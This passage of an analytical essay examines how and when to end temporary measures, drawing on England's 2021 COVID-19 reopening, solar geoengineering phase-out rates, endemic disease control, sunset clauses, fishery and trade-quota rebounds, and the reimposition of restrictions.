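The Delta variant delayed the last step of England's 2021 COVID-19 roadmap. Keeling, Dyson and colleagues (2022), in *Comparison of the 2021 COVID-19 roadmap projections against public health data in England*, estimated that Delta was about 67% more transmissible than the Alpha variant, which had driven the winter wave. The government paused for four weeks and gave 7 million more vaccine doses in that time. *Statistical and agent-based modelling of the transmissibility of different SARS-CoV-2 variants* forecast in June that a month's delay would greatly reduce the coming wave but not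 prevent it. By 19 July, 68.2% of adults had received two doses, according to *Non-pharmaceutical interventions, vaccination, and the SARS-CoV-2 delta variant in England*.

Cases were rising quickly when the UK government lifted the remaining COVID-19 rules. In *Moving to step 4 of the roadmap* (2021), it explained that schools were about to close for the summer, people could meet outdoors and hospitals were less busy than they would be in winter. It was reasonable to consider the time of year, because waiting until autumn could have moved the wave into a season of higher transmission.

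Hospital admissions then plateaued for about four months, at no more than about a quarter of the January peak. The United Kingdom recorded roughly 16,000 deaths between 19 July and the end of November. Keeling and colleagues had expected people to mix freely as soon as the law allowed, but people changed their habits much more slowly. The actual release was therefore more gradual than the legal one, and voluntary caution contributed to England's good result.

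Five weeks was also barely long enough to see the effect of a step. On 8 June, three weeks after step 3, the modellers still could not tell what effect it had had. If infections double every ten days, they grow about sevenfold in the four weeks it takes for a step's effect to show in the data. That is tolerable if infections start low or vaccines prevent most of the hospital admissions that would otherwise follow. Mainland China left no comparable interval when it reopened in the winter of 2022–23.

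### A hundred years for one degree

Gradual release is most useful for solar geoengineering, where the main danger is the speed of warming. If geoengineering masks 1 °C of warming and people and ecosystems can tolerate an extra 0.1 °C per decade, the phase-out takes 100 years. Parker and Irvine allow 0.2 °C per decade, which gives 50 years per degree. At 0.5 °C per decade it would take 20 years, but they note that most people consider that rate dangerous.

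These figures leave out the warming that greenhouse gases cause in the meantime. If total warming must stay below 0.2 °C per decade, the phase-out can add only the difference between that limit and the warming from greenhouse gases.

| Change in temperature from greenhouse gases, per decade | Room for phase-out, per decade | Time to phase out 1 °C |
|---|---|---|
| +0.2 °C | None | Never |
| +0.1 °C | 0.1 °C | 100 years |
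| None | 0.2 °C | 50 years |
| −0.1 °C, because people remove carbon dioxide from the air | 0.3 °C | 33 years |

MacMartin, Caldeira and Keith (2014), in *Solar geoengineering to limit the rate of temperature change*, studied a programme designed to be temporary. It slows warming without trying to stop it, so the cooling shrinks to nothing once greenhouse gases stabilise. On a moderate emissions path, temperature would otherwise rise by up to about 0.3 °C per decade. Limiting the rise to 0.1 °C per decade took 160 years of geoengineering in their simulations, and nearly twice as long on a higher emissions path. They showed that operators could keep the warming rate within a limit by regularly adjusting the cooling to the observed temperature.

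Later estimates of how long programmes must last are not much shorter. Baur and colleagues (2023), in *The deployment length of solar radiation modification*, examined geoengineering used until people have removed enough carbon dioxide. The length can easily exceed a century. It depends on emissions cuts, the amount of removal and how strongly the climate responds, so nobody starting such a programme could know its end date.

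A slower phase-out is not necessarily safer, because it also lengthens the time in which a disaster could stop the flights. At 0.1 °C per decade, the masked warming takes 60 years to fall from 1 °C to 0.4 °C, the level below which Parker and Irvine think a sudden stop would be tolerable. At 0.2 °C per decade, it takes 30 years. If a disaster that grounds the aircraft has a 0.9% chance of happening each year, the chance of one during that time is about 42% for the slower phase-out and 24% for the faster one.

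### When a slow release makes things worse

With an endemic infection, a gradual release can give the susceptible pool more time to grow. In the main example from Hollingsworth and colleagues, a year of control had already raised the pool from 200,000 to about 213,000. If officials then relax the control gradually over two more years, the infection stays rare for most of that time and the pool grows to nearly 240,000. When the control finally ends, the excess of susceptible people that feeds the outbreak is roughly three times as large as after an abrupt stop, and each case infects almost 1.2 others instead of 1.07.

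In a re-alerting race, slowing both countries down can widen the dangerous gap between them. Suppose Fast and Slow, which needed one day and four days to re-alert, each took ten times as long so that their leaders had time to calm down. Fast's lead would grow from three days to 30.

### Known end dates and sunset clauses

When everyone knows the date a slowing measure will end, companies can prepare for it by stockpiling materials or building capacity. They can also wait for the measure to end instead of adapting to it. A factory owner who expects a pollution limit to lapse in five years has little reason to buy filters.

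The size of a rebound depends heavily on whether moving first brings an advantage, as the Alaskan halibut fishery shows. In the early 1990s regulators opened it for only a few days a year, often 24 hours at a time. Crews waited with their gear loaded and then fished without stopping, even in bad weather, because other crews would catch any fish they left. In 1995 regulators gave each owner a fixed share of the annual catch. The season now lasts about eight months, since an early start no longer brings a larger catch. The Soviet Union gained a lead of almost eight months in large atmospheric nuclear tests by resuming first in 1961, but it gained none by resuming in 1987, because the United States had never stopped testing.

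A gradual schedule doesn't prevent a rush if governments leave much of the release until the end. From 1995, rich countries had ten years to phase out import quotas on textiles and clothing, but the rules let them keep quotas on 49% of import volume until the last day. Chinese manufacturers had years to prepare for the end of the quotas on 1 January 2005, and their exports to Europe surged. The European Union agreed new limits with China that June. Retailers hurried to import before the limits took effect, and by August tens of millions of garments were stuck at European ports.

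A *sunset clause* ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it. Whether companies prepare for that date depends on how likely renewal is. Suppose preparing costs a company $1 million and earns it $3 million if the law lapses. Preparing pays if the chance of a lapse is above one in three. A fixed end date makes the lapse almost certain, so the company prepares. If legislators nearly always renew, the company doesn't prepare. If the vote looks close, the company prepares and lobbies against renewal, which makes a lapse more likely.

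Sunset clauses make it easier to pass a measure and force legislators to review it. But if legislators fail to act, the measure ends whether or not that is safe. It would be safer to let a measure continue until inspectors confirm that an exit condition holds, with a regular vote on whether to repeal it sooner.

Ending a measure when a condition holds can also give people a reason to bring that condition about. New South Wales set its 70% target partly to encourage vaccination, according to *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia’s pandemic response*. People who wanted restaurants to reopen had a reason to get vaccinated, which a fixed reopening date would not have given them. The incentive is harmful if officials choose a poor indicator. A government that promises to reopen when reported cases fall below 100 a day can reach that number by testing less.

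Dates are easier to plan around than conditions, and some Australian states turned their reopening conditions into dates. According to *Modelling herd immunity requirements in Queensland*, Queensland announced a border opening for the day it expected to reach 80% vaccination coverage, while Tasmania waited until it had reached 90%. Western Australia announced that it would open on 5 February 2022, then cancelled the date in January because of Omicron. When it opened on 3 March, the share of adults with a third dose had risen from about a quarter to about two-thirds. The delay protected many people, but families and businesses had already made plans around the February date.

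Australia's COVID-19 Response Inquiry (2024) concluded that the national plan was clear but lacked detail, and that governments should agree the steps and triggers for winding down before the next emergency. England's approach, which set an earliest date for each step and tests to meet before taking it, seems the best of these arrangements. People could plan roughly, and the delay of step 4 showed that ministers would move a date when the facts changed. However, officials may keep finding reasons to wait, which a fixed date prevents.

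### Reimposing a measure

The Dutch government closed nightclubs again on 10 July 2021, two weeks after reopening them. COVID-19 cases began to fall later that month, and hospital admissions stayed far below their earlier peaks. Quick reimposition worked because officials saw the rise within days and the closure took effect at once. Sri Lanka met neither condition when malaria returned in the 1960s. Thin surveillance missed the resurgence, and some mosquitoes had become resistant to DDT by the time spraying resumed.

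The time available to restart a measure differs greatly between hazards, and even between methods. Operators would have several months to restart aerosol flights in the stratosphere, but Parker and Irvine estimate that they might have only weeks if they had instead cooled the planet by brightening low clouds over the sea.

Governments also need public consent and one another's cooperation to reimpose a measure. England planned to bring back restrictions only as a last resort, and used milder ones against Omicron in December 2021. Keeling and colleagues found that warnings alone had made people much more careful, so the rules were only partly responsible for the result. In Australia, according to the inquiry, trust between leaders eroded as the emergency went on. A measure that is easy to reimpose in its first month may become nearly impossible to bring back by its third year.

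### Measures that nobody can keep up

If none of the exit conditions is likely to hold, there is a case for never starting. Hollingsworth and colleagues advise officials who probably can't sustain a non-immunising control indefinitely to consider the build-up of susceptible people before using it against an endemic infection. They do not recommend stopping existing programmes. In their results for perfect controls, the worst excess comes at intermediate lengths, so they suggest either ending such a control almost immediately, if R0 is small, or continuing it as long as possible. Parker and Irvine cite a similar proposal by Kruger (2015), who would allow geoengineering only with an "exit plan" for removing carbon dioxide on a very large scale, and would include the cost of that removal in the cost of geoengineering.

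The main objection is that a remedy may arrive in the time gained. This is a very strong objection for a new epidemic, because a government that slows the spread in the hope of a vaccine risks mainly the burden of the restrictions. With an endemic infection, the same delay can leave people worse off if no remedy arrives.

Suppose a temporary control leads at worst to 40% more infections than no control, but a vaccine that arrives before it ends would cut infections by 80%. Judged at that worst point, the control is worth starting only if the vaccine has more than a one-in-three chance of arriving in time. A much smaller chance is enough if the control is judged by total infections over the long run, which a temporary control hardly changes.

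The chance of developing a vaccine is hard to estimate. In April 1984 the US health secretary, Margaret Heckler, hoped to have an HIV vaccine ready for testing in about two years, and there is still no approved one. COVID-19 vaccines succeeded in large trials within a year of the virus's discovery. Researchers already had experience with vaccines against related coronaviruses, so waiting for a COVID-19 vaccine was much more likely to succeed.
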